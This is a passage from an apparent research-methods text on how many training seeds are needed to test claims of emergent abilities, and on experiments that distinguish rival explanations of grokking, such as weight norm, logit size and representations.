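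Exact-match scoring alone could have produced the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the runs by the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over all answers. They used the worst token because mistakes are rare, and an average over all tokens would hide them. The addition runs still formed two clusters. On counting, the failed runs formed a broad hump, which is weaker evidence for two clusters.

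For a test closer to real language models, they used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random values, or seeds, for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better.

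Guessing among four options earns 25%, so a model that scores near zero is not giving valid answers. As the researchers say, the two clusters separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that had not. Using the format is a real but modest ability, and the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge of the exam subjects. The comparison between model sizes is even less controlled. At 10% MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at or above the guessing level, but it had gone through its training data five times and the smaller model only twice.

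The loss on the correct MMLU answers also fell into clusters at the 10% mixture. To check that these were not just chance bumps in the histogram, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985. The test uses a curve showing the share of runs at or below each score. If scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If half the runs score near 0 and half near 60, the curve climbs, runs level across the gap and then climbs again, which no single-peaked distribution can match. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the single-peaked curve that fits it best. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if there were really only one peak, was below 0.001.

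A significant dip is evidence against one peak. It does not show how many clusters there are or what separates them, and with a handful of runs the test has almost no power. Zhao and colleagues had 80 runs, and they also got a significant result on a third task, in which small networks learned to turn English statements into questions. Most six-layer networks applied the correct grammatical rule every time, and some applied a simpler but wrong rule every time. The general training loss of 80 language model runs formed one smooth peak, so somebody watching only that loss would not have known that the runs differed.

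### Why neither camp is comfortable

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that jumps should fade under a continuous metric. In these experiments, the clusters remained under a continuous metric, the worst-token loss, and in some cases this loss also showed clusters among weak runs that were not visible in accuracy. A curve drawn through one run per size would jump under either metric. The 2023 explanation cannot account for these clusters among runs that differ only in their seed. However, the concern about format still applies to the MMLU result, and the worst-token loss is only one of several possible continuous measures.

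If the chance that a training run produces an ability rises from 10% to 90% over a range of model sizes, there is no single size at which the ability appears, although people who defend emergent abilities usually speak of one. The published threshold then depends partly on which random seed the developers used, and much smaller models might have gained the ability with different seeds.

Anyone claiming sharpness therefore has to state which quantity changes sharply. It might be the score of a single run, the average score over seeds, the share of runs that succeed, or the smallest size at which any run succeeds. In the addition experiment, the single-run score and the smallest successful size changed abruptly, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly did not. The meaning of unpredictability also changes, because the most anyone could forecast for a single large model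 is its probability of success and its likely score if it succeeds.

### What a few runs can rule out

If a fraction q of runs succeeds at a given size and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.2, three runs all miss the ability 51% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. With q = 0.1, it takes 29.

If all n training runs fail, the data are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate q for which (1 − q)^n is at least 0.05. The highest such rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n.

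| Runs | Chance of missing an ability that 20% of runs acquire | Highest success rate still compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 14 | 4% | 19% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

Three failures out of three are thus compatible with an ability that most runs would acquire. When all 250 one-layer counting networks fail at one width, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 1.2%, which is good evidence that such networks can't learn the task under that training recipe. The same rule applies when every run succeeds. The main text of "Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities" gives 80 seeds for each Qwen2.5 mixture, but an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model. If none of 80 runs failed, the true failure rate is probably below 4%, but if none of 20 failed, it could be as high as 14%.

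Too few runs can also produce a false jump. Suppose the ability appears in 40% of training runs at one model size and 60% at the next, a modest improvement. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see failure followed by success with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The reverse, in which the ability seems to vanish, happens 16% of the time. With three runs at each size, three failures followed by three successes would happen about 5% of the time.

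The effect is stronger on a longer curve. Success rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% at six sizes would be the most gradual rise that six points allow. Yet about 61% of single-run curves would show one clean step from failure to success, which could fall between any two adjacent sizes. The rest would go up, down and up again.

### Choosing the number

Researchers usually choose the number of seeds based on the smallest difference worth detecting, which should come from the claim. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) sets out the method for comparing two algorithms. The researcher accepts some risk of a false alarm, conventionally 5%, and some risk of missing a real difference, often 20%. With those risks, each group needs about 16 × (σ/d)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds and d is the smallest difference that matters, so halving d quadruples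 the number of runs. If the standard deviation is 5 points, for example, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per group, a gain of 3 points takes about 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 100.

The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, but it gives a reasonable estimate for clustered ones too. If half the runs score 0 and half score 100, the standard deviation is 50 points, and detecting a 20-point rise in the average takes about 100 seeds at each size. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 80% takes only a dozen or so seeds. Smaller changes need many more, and they are easily mistaken for jumps when there is only one run at each size.

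The illustrative plan for three-digit addition had twenty seeds per size and a kill criterion of 20 points. Suppose each run either masters addition or fails completely, and the true share of runs that master it rises from 25% to 75%. The measured rise would still fall below 20 points about 1% of the time. With three seeds, that would happen 17% of the time, and the researchers would abandon a true claim because of chance.

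The method's weak point is that σ, the spread between runs, is unknown before training. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition across groups of speakers, estimated σ from six runs and derived seed counts that ranged from 1 to 94 depending on the measure. It describes such counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude, and the 94 as meaning "more than anyone will train". On one measure, the requirement fell from five seeds to one when the training data roughly doubled, so an estimate of σ taken from another setting can be badly wrong. A short pilot helps, as long as the plan states whether the pilot runs will count towards the final result.

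Testing each model on more questions does not replace training more models. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for agents that move through simulated mazes, separates four sources of variation: the training seed, the difficulty of the map, how well particular seeds suit particular maps, and the noise between repeated evaluations. Extra evaluations reduce the noise and extra maps reduce the map effects, but only more seeds reduce the variation between seeds. The researchers committed to 30 seeds before any run started.

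Researchers can also easily count the wrong thing as a run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that write notes into a memory and later read them back, so that false notes can multiply. In their study, a seed fixes one run of the agent and its memory, without any training. They ran several language models on each seed, but the results on the same seed were so similar that each seed counted as only about 1.3 independent runs.

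With 3 seeds, 15 runs split 8 to 7 between the two outcomes. With 44 seeds, the split was 39 to 173. The correlation between how readily a model copied false notes early on and how often falsehoods took over its memory fell from 0.98 to somewhere between 0.31 and 0.80. Using few seeds had hidden real patterns as well as producing false ones, since a second ranking of the models was imperfect with 3 seeds but exact with 44.

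### What happened in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into this problem earlier than most. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will always show a large difference, but published comparisons at the time used five runs or fewer. Some researchers reported only their best runs. Colas and colleagues gave a similar warning, with an example in which two algorithms with the same true performance appeared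 to differ (p = 0.031) when each was run with five seeds.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five published algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a researcher with only a few runs would have concluded. The median score, which the field used to rank algorithms, became stable only with 50 to 100 runs, while papers typically had 3 to 10. One published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed. Since few laboratories could do 100 runs, the team recommended reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and averaging the middle half of the scores, which varies less from sample to sample than the median.

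Researchers were slow to follow the advice, at least on seed counts. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, reviewed the papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2022 and found 18 that used a popular set of simulated robots. Eleven of them used 3 to 5 runs, and three used more than 10.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about a third of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve, and several had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, but the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not extend low enough to include those runs. Researchers planning to test an emergence claim should therefore commit to reporting every run's score, since a mean and an error bar can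 hide the clusters at issue.

### Adding seeds after looking

Suppose a researcher trains five seeds per group, gets p = 0.08 and decides to train five more. This biases the result, because nobody adds seeds after getting p = 0.04. Each extra test as the data accumulate is another chance to get p < 0.05 when there is no effect. With five evenly spaced tests, the false-positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated 100 tests per study and got false positives in 37.6% of studies. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that a researcher who keeps adding data and retesting indefinitely is almost certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually, even when there is no effect.

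Letting results decide when to stop training can bias a claim of emergence. Suppose a researcher keeps training models of one size until one succeeds, then reports the share of successes. If the true success rate is 20%, the reported share will average about 40%. Stopping after the first failure in a smaller model, because failure was expected, makes the reported share too low. A researcher who does both can report a threshold where none exists.

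The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance, but there are valid ways to keep it flexible. AdaStop, developed by Mathieu and colleagues, adds runs in batches and uses stricter criteria to compensate for checking the results repeatedly. In one comparison, five runs per algorithm were enough to separate two algorithms on one simulated robot, while on another robot the same pair reached the maximum of 30 without a detectable difference. Researchers must fix the batch size and the maximum beforehand. For small samples, AdaStop's strict guarantee covers only the claim that two sets of scores are distributed differently, and its guarantee about their averages requires large samples.

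An e-value is a measure of evidence that researchers can update as data arrive. If there is no effect, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so researchers can stop or continue at any time and for any reason. Testing this way has somewhat less power than the best test for a number of runs fixed in advance.

### Models that are trained once

Nobody is going to train a frontier model fourteen times, and repeating runs becomes impractical well below the frontier. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short phase of training on artificial symbols helps a language model later. Its runs at 3 billion parameters used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, so the study trained most configurations once and used three seeds only for the one its conclusions relied on most. In that configuration, all three seeds showed an effect in the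 same direction within each category of task. If the method did nothing, the seeds would still agree in any one category a quarter of the time, so the argument has to rest mostly on the sizes of the effects.

A single training run can support a claim about one model, such as "this model can add three-digit numbers", if the test is good. A claim about a model size, such as "models of this size can add", needs more than one run, because a single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Checkpoints from the same run don't help, since they all share one seed. Developers who want to make claims about size have to rely on cheaper experiments, which differ in what they leave out.

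Zhao and colleagues used partial reinitialisation on Qwen2.5, which keeps most of a trained model and so reduces the compute needed for 80 runs. All 80 copies therefore start with the same lower layers, which could make them more alike than models trained from scratch, but training them briefly on little data might make them less alike. The method shows that copies of a real language model can split into clusters, but the proportions aren't a reliable guide to ordinary training.

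Another option is to train many small models. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of cleaning web pages for training text, compares two versions of a training corpus with five seeds each at 400 million parameters, its smallest scale, and describes this as common practice. The worst run on one corpus beat the best run on the other, which is convincing at that scale. For an emergence claim, however, the smallest scale is the worst place to measure the spread. If every small model fails, the seeds agree perfectly, and they begin to disagree only near the threshold. To be useful, the set of models has to include sizes at which some runs succeed and some fail. Larger academic models can also vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the scores of eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model varied widely on several benchmarks, even when only the starting values changed and the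 order of the data stayed fixed.

Public collections of checkpoints let many researchers use the same training runs. The largest open collection for this purpose is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) says its authors know of no other public collection with several seeds and several checkpoints, but van der Wal and colleagues list two smaller predecessors. They also mention ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, whose checkpoints remain unpublished.

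In the first findings from the collection, benchmark accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. But models with similar accuracy agreed only moderately on individual questions, and on four of the eight benchmarks every model scored no better than chance, so those benchmarks could not reveal differences between seeds.

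Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same models but looked at single prompts instead of averages. On one prompt, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten seeds did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Ten successes in ten runs put the success rate at 74% or more, with 95% confidence. Seeds learned the task at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

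The probability of the correct token also jumped within a short stretch of training, so the pass-or-fail score did not cause the jump. When the researchers copied attention patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. This supports Zhao and colleagues' account in models trained from scratch on ordinary text. The tasks are elementary, though. Performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, which helps explain why benchmark averages look so smooth.

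Repeated fine-tuning is the only practical substitute for repeating the full training of a large model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using a low-compute method that trains small additions to the network. Three runs with identical data and settings but different random seeds varied by 7.7 points in accuracy, more than the effect of any change in data or recipe tested. The paper calculates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

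All three models nevertheless reasoned entirely in Greek, and at nearly the same length. One seed might have been enough for a claim about language, but a claim about accuracy needed many. Repeating the fine-tuning can't measure the effect of luck in the original training, because every copy starts from the same finished model. It is the right experiment for claims about what fine-tuning itself does, such as those about emergent misalignment, and the Greek study recommends running the repeats before comparing any recipes.

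## Ruling out other causes: what explains grokking

More training runs can show that a jump is real, but not what caused it. Many groups have reproduced grokking, yet researchers have disagreed about its cause since the first report in 2022. Much of the disagreement has been about the overall size of a network's weights.

### The original finding

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. They used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 equals 3 modulo 97. The numbers appeared as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3. In the best-known experiment, the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97.

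The network got almost all of its training problems right within 1,000 steps (updates of the weights). On problems it had not seen, it did little better than chance for the first 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right.

The delay depends heavily on the set-up and is longest when the training set is barely large enough. On a table of permutations, each 1% cut in the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%, whereas with plenty of data the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other methods. According to an appendix, Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for the million-step run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. This matters because several later explanations attributed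 grokking to weight decay or its effects.

The original experiments used three seeds, or seven for the timing curves, but later work has reproduced the finding. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained ten ordinary networks on addition modulo 97 as a baseline, and all ten grokked, after a median of about 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, two statistical methods that don't use neural networks. An explanation based on the inner workings of neural networks therefore can't cover every case.

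### Five explanations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the sudden rise in the curve as the result of a gradual process. They analyzed a small transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it placed the numbers around circles and added them by combining rotations, using standard trigonometric identities. Researchers call the part of a network that carries out such a procedure a circuit. Once they knew which frequencies the finished circuit used, they measured how well the network performed at earlier checkpoints with only those frequencies and without them.

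The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 epochs. The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen examples stayed flat. The network shed its memorised answers over the next 4,600 epochs, and its performance on unseen examples did not jump until then. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found the same three phases, partly overlapping, in a network that learned a different kind of operation table.

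These measurements show what happens during the plateau, but not why it lasts so long. They also depend on hindsight, because researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review). Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay drives the process, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorising the answers requires. Varma and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of competing circuits, and also used it to predict that a network can lose a rule it has learned.

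In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) held a network's weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) at various values, trained the network as well as they could at each, and plotted the resulting losses. The training loss was low at every norm above a certain value, w_c, but the loss on unseen examples was low only near w_c. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training examples without generalising. Once it fits them, minimising the training loss further changes the weights very little, and only weight decay slowly brings the norm down towards w_c.

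On this account, the delay is the time the norm takes to fall from its starting value w₀ to w_c. If weight decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ, that time is ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Liu and colleagues found that the delay in a transformer was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. They also produced grokking in a network that classifies handwritten digits by enlarging its starting weights and training it on only 1,000 images. Grokking almost disappeared from modular addition when they gave a transformer smaller starting weights and held the norm constant.

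Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attributed the delay to a change in how the network learns. In "lazy" training, a network mostly recombines its initial features and hardly alters them. This can be enough to fit the training examples but not to capture the rule. The network learns the rule only later, when it develops new features. Their main experiment used a two-layer network that learned a polynomial by plain gradient descent, with no weight decay. By rescaling the network's output, they controlled how quickly it learned new features, and so whether it grokked.

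That experiment used squared error as the loss. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) asked why deeper networks, and networks trained with the more common cross-entropy loss, often need weight decay to grok. Such a network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Once a network gets all its training examples right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor. This doesn't change its answers, so it doesn't improve accuracy on unseen examples.

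If the logits keep growing, the correct one eventually leads the others by more than about 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding then removes the others' contribution to the softmax sum. The loss becomes exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer provides a learning signal. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their account, the growth of the logits explains the delay, and softmax collapse explains why many networks without weight decay never generalise.

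They tested the two parts separately. To prevent collapse, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without any regularisation (weight decay and other pressures towards simpler solutions). To stop the logits growing, they removed the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down, and a transformer reached 100% on unseen subtraction problems within 400 steps. But this second experiment doesn't distinguish their account from the one in *Omnigrok*. In plain gradient descent, an update at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm, so Liu and colleagues would also have expected the delay to shrink.

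Finally, in some settings there may be no sudden change to explain. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that even a linear network learning a linear rule can grok, and that the sharp rise in its accuracy can be an artifact of how accuracy is measured. An answer counts as correct once its error falls below a cutoff, so accuracy can jump while the error shrinks steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a cutoff to score image models, and *Omnigrok* used one in the toy example that introduces its theory.

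A cutoff can't explain the original finding, because it can't make the loss itself rise and then fall. In Power and colleagues' plot for modular division, the loss on unseen problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

### Three claims about the weight norm

The circuit, the norm, the features and the logits all change before or during the jump, so each is a correlate of grokking. A cause is something that would change the outcome if it alone were different. To test whether one of them is a cause, researchers can intervene on it and compare the result with otherwise identical runs. This is difficult because an intervention usually changes more than its target.

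"The weight norm explains grokking" could mean any of three things.

- The norm could be necessary, in the sense that a network can't grok unless its norm falls to a particular range. A single reliable run that groks while its norm stays outside that range, or rises, would refute this.
- The right norm could be sufficient, so that any network that fits its training examples at that norm also generalises. Two networks with the same norm, only one of which generalises, would refute this.
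- The norm could set the timing. This would be wrong if researchers held the norm at several levels and the delay stayed the same. A counterexample to the norm being necessary or sufficient has no bearing on it.

*Omnigrok* contains all three without separating them. It describes generalising solutions as concentrated near w_c, predicts that a network with large starting weights and no regularisation will not generalise, and gives the formula for the delay. Its abstract calls the mismatch between the two loss curves "the cause for grokking".

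The paper also leaves room to explain away a counterexample. One of its networks, which predicted a property of molecules, grokked without weight decay. Liu and colleagues concluded that "implicit regularizations" must exist, meaning tendencies of the training procedure that act like weight decay. They may be right, since gradient descent does have such tendencies. But if any grokking without weight decay counts as evidence of implicit regularisation, no such run can count against the theory. Checking whether the weight norm fell would have been a fairer test.

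### Counterexamples

Prieto and colleagues found that the weight norm rose substantially while networks with the modified softmax grokked. They concluded that neither regularisation nor a change to the weight norm is necessary for grokking. Because they had changed the loss function, a defender of the claim could still limit it to networks with the ordinary softmax.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, list further cases of grokking without a falling norm. Golechha reported grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm increased. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the norm often grew as the network generalised. Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that all grokking requires a falling norm.

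Other studies compared networks with similar norms. Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse network generalised faster than a dense one with the same norm. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared networks of different depths. Their norm curves largely overlapped, but they generalised in clearly different ways. The norm fell smoothly throughout and did not indicate when the jumps in generalisation would come.

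These comparisons show that the norm alone doesn't predict when a network will generalise. They are weaker evidence against *Omnigrok*, because sparse and dense networks, or deep and shallow ones, might each have their own w_c. The theory also concerns networks trained as well as possible at a fixed norm, whereas a network in ordinary training may only pass through that norm.

None of these cases shows that the norm has no effect on timing. For that, somebody had to change the norm.

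### Holding the norm in place

Truong and colleagues did this in 2026 with a simple network that learned addition modulo 59. In ordinary training, the network grokked when its weight norm had fallen to about 54.5, and changing the amount of training data shifted this value by only 1 to 2%. On its own, that looks like a threshold. They then trained new networks, rescaling all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the usual value, with 16 seeds at each level.

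| Norm held at (usual value = 1) | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every level of the norm, so they did not need to reach a particular one. But the delay before grokking grew roughly exponentially with the norm, and was about 19 times as long at the highest level as at the lowest. An eightfold change in the learning rate (the size of each update) changed the delay by a factor of only about two. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterwards, had little effect because training soon brought the norm back.

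The experiment also shows why researchers should state how long they will train. At the highest norm, no network grokked in the first 20,000 steps, but most did by 30,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier limited training to 20,000 steps, which they say led them to report that a high norm prevents grokking. A small transformer held at 1.15 times its usual norm seemed stuck after 30,000 steps, but it grokked at around 74,000.

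The same paper reports limits to the timing effect. The effect largely disappeared in a transformer with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network and so makes the size of most weights irrelevant. On sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few bits of a longer string, the researchers could get the same long delays by using less weight decay, so the high norm had no effect there beyond what weak regularisation could produce.

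The results limit an earlier theory from the same group. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem that a delay is possible only if the norm is higher after memorisation than after generalisation. In the later experiments, the norm stayed the same, yet the delay lasted thousands of steps. The theorem still holds because it covers only training in which weight decay is free to shrink the weights, and the constant rescaling breaks that assumption. But it does not give a condition for grokking in general.

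### What else the intervention changed

Multiplying all the weights by a constant also makes the logits larger, so the experiment had changed both the weight norm and the logits. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated them by dividing the logits by a fixed number before computing the loss. That number is not one of the weights, so it can shrink the logits without affecting the norm.

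At the usual norm, the median network grokked after 3,675 steps. Raising the norm by 15% increased this to 12,600 steps. Truong then kept the norm at the higher level and divided the logits by 1.7, which reduced the delay to 3,450 steps. Matching the logits' size to that in the ordinary runs removed 83% of the extra delay, and 89% for addition modulo 97. The time needed to fit the training examples barely changed, so dividing the logits had not simply sped up training overall.

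With cross-entropy loss, then, the weight norm affects the timing of grokking mostly by changing the size of the logits. This brings the weight-norm account close to that of Prieto and colleagues, who a year earlier had attributed grokking to growing logits. With squared error, the targets fix the size of the outputs, so dividing the outputs has much less effect. Raising the norm still made the wait 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, for unknown reasons.

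Truong also checked whether the rescaling operation itself caused the delay. He saved networks at step 800, when they had fitted their training examples but had not yet generalised, and continued training each one in several ways. The median network took another 7,200 steps to grok when the norm was held where it was, and about 24,000 when the norm was raised by 15% and held there. Both versions used the same rescaling, so the difference came from the level of the norm.

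Another check raised doubts about the results at the highest norms. At 1.25 times the usual norm, networks grokked after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, close to the 26,000 or so that the exponential law predicts. But when Truong repeated the runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the networks had not grokked after 60,000 steps. Rounding errors had apparently made grokking happen sooner, whereas in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues they had prevented it. The table's figure for a norm of 1.30 may have the same problem. So the conclusion that a high norm only delays grokking is well supported up to about 1.15 times the usual value. Above that, runs of 60,000 steps are too short to distinguish a very long delay from prevention.

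### Changing what the network represents

Howe intervened on the network's internal representations instead. He added a term to the loss that pulled the representations of training examples in the same group together and pushed those in different groups apart. In one version, he grouped problems by sum, which is the structure the task requires. In another, he grouped them by difference, which combines the same circular features differently. In a third, he grouped them at random. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 networks grokked with the sum groups, 14 of 15 with the difference groups, and none of 20 with the random groups.

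Howe concludes that the delay is the time a network takes to form the right representation. His experiment gives good evidence that the wrong structure can hinder grokking, and weaker evidence that the right structure helps. The fastest network had the sum groups and grokked after 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the ordinary network with the same seed. But all ten ordinary networks grokked, while more than a quarter of those with the sum groups did not.

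The extra term had also increased the norm to two or three times its usual level. To check whether the norm explained the results, Howe recorded it at each step of the runs with the sum groups and imposed the same values on ordinary networks. None of the 15 ordinary networks grokked, so the norm cannot be the complete explanation.

Howe's experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the norm on timing. If the exponential law held at twice the usual norm, the delay before grokking would be more than a thousand times as long, far beyond Howe's limit of 50,000 epochs. The logits of these networks had also grown enormous, as Truong's account would predict.

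In a further experiment, Howe held the norm low, and networks grokked a median of 8.6 times as fast as the baseline. He calls this method "standalone", but the loss still included the term that grouped problems by their sum, so the experiment can't show how much of the speed-up came from the norm.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes another cause, a fall in spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over many directions. In all ten runs of one experiment, spectral entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, while the weight norm rose and then levelled off. To keep the entropy high, the researchers mixed a tenth of another example's representation into each example's representation during training. This delayed grokking by an average of about 5,000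 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to match the norm of ordinary runs, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and two of the 30 networks did not grok.

They took this as evidence that entropy, not the norm, is the main cause of the delay. The experiment does show that something other than the norm can delay grokking. But mixing examples together also makes the training task harder, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the change in entropy. The norm was the same in both groups, so the comparison can't show how much it matters. The paper also reports that in a simpler type of network the entropy fell without grokking, so low entropy is not sufficient for grokking.

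Truong is the first author of all four papers on norm and entropy, and Howe thanks him for comments on a draft. These results come from closely connected researchers working on small networks, mostly with modular addition. Other groups have yet to confirm them.

### Criteria for the original claim

Liu and colleagues could already hold a network's norm constant in 2022, so they had the main tool for testing their claim. For small networks that learn modular addition with cross-entropy loss, they could have published criteria like these, with illustrative numbers:

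1. We will train ten seeds in each condition. If a network has not generalised when training ends, we will report the number of steps and will not say that the condition prevents grokking. If the training loss reaches exactly zero, we will repeat the runs in 64-bit arithmetic.
2. We will hold the norm constant in ten networks soon after they have fitted their training examples. If three or more still grok after a delay, we will give up the claim that grokking requires a falling norm. Appeals to implicit regularisation will not change this.
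3. We will hold ten networks at w_c and train them for ten times the usual delay. If three or more fail to generalise, we will give up the claim that the right norm is sufficient.
4. We will hold the norm at 0.85, 1 and 1.15 times w_c. If the median delay at the highest level is less than 1.5 times that at the lowest, we will give up the claim that the norm sets the timing. Otherwise we will repeat the highest level with the logits scaled back to their usual size. If more than half of the extra delay disappears, we will say that the norm acts through the logits.

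Truong's experiment would have refuted the claim that the norm must fall. When he held the norm at its step-800 value, all twelve networks still grokked, for both of the moduli he tried. Researchers could have run this experiment in 2022, and it could have prevented several years of argument over whether grokking requires weight decay or a falling norm. An even easier check would have been to repeat the run without weight decay that Power and colleagues had already published, and record the norm.

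The narrow claim of sufficiency would have survived, at least in this setting, because all 16 networks that Truong and colleagues held at the usual norm generalised. The published counterexamples compare different architectures, or networks in the middle of ordinary training, so they refute a broader claim. *Omnigrok* never clearly made or ruled out that broader claim, so much of the dispute was about wording.

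The timing claim would have easily passed its first test, with a ninefold difference between the lowest and highest levels. It would then have needed rewording, because 83 to 89% of the extra delay disappeared once the logits were back to their usual size. Researchers in 2022 might not have thought to include that second test, since they can only list the rival causes they think of. But a rule that they must list everything their intervention changes would probably have led them to include it, because it's clear from the outset that larger weights produce larger outputs.

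Criteria like these would not have settled whether circuits or norms explain grokking, because the two accounts mostly concern different things. Nanda and colleagues describe what forms in the network during the plateau, while the norm experiments concern how long the plateau lasts. No result could show that entropy is the "primary driver" of the delay until somebody defines "primary driver". Mixing in a tenth of another example's representation added about 5,000 steps, and raising the norm by 15% in a different network added about 9,000. The researchers would have to decide how large a change in entropy is equivalent to a 15% change in the norm before they could say which cause matters more.

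## Writing a rule that can kill the claim

A kill criterion can be useless even when it specifies a number. The test may be too small to detect the effect, the measuring code may be broken, or the result that would refute the claim may be very unlikely even if the claim is false. Three studies from 2026 used detailed rules that their authors had written before seeing the data. Their reports include examples of all three problems and some rules that worked.

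### What goes into the rule

A prediction can rule something out and still be a weak test of a theory. *Asking Statistical Questions*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl's comparison of theories to weather forecasts. A theory earns little credit for correctly predicting that it will rain at some point in April, but it deserves attention if it correctly predicts the seven days on which it will rain.

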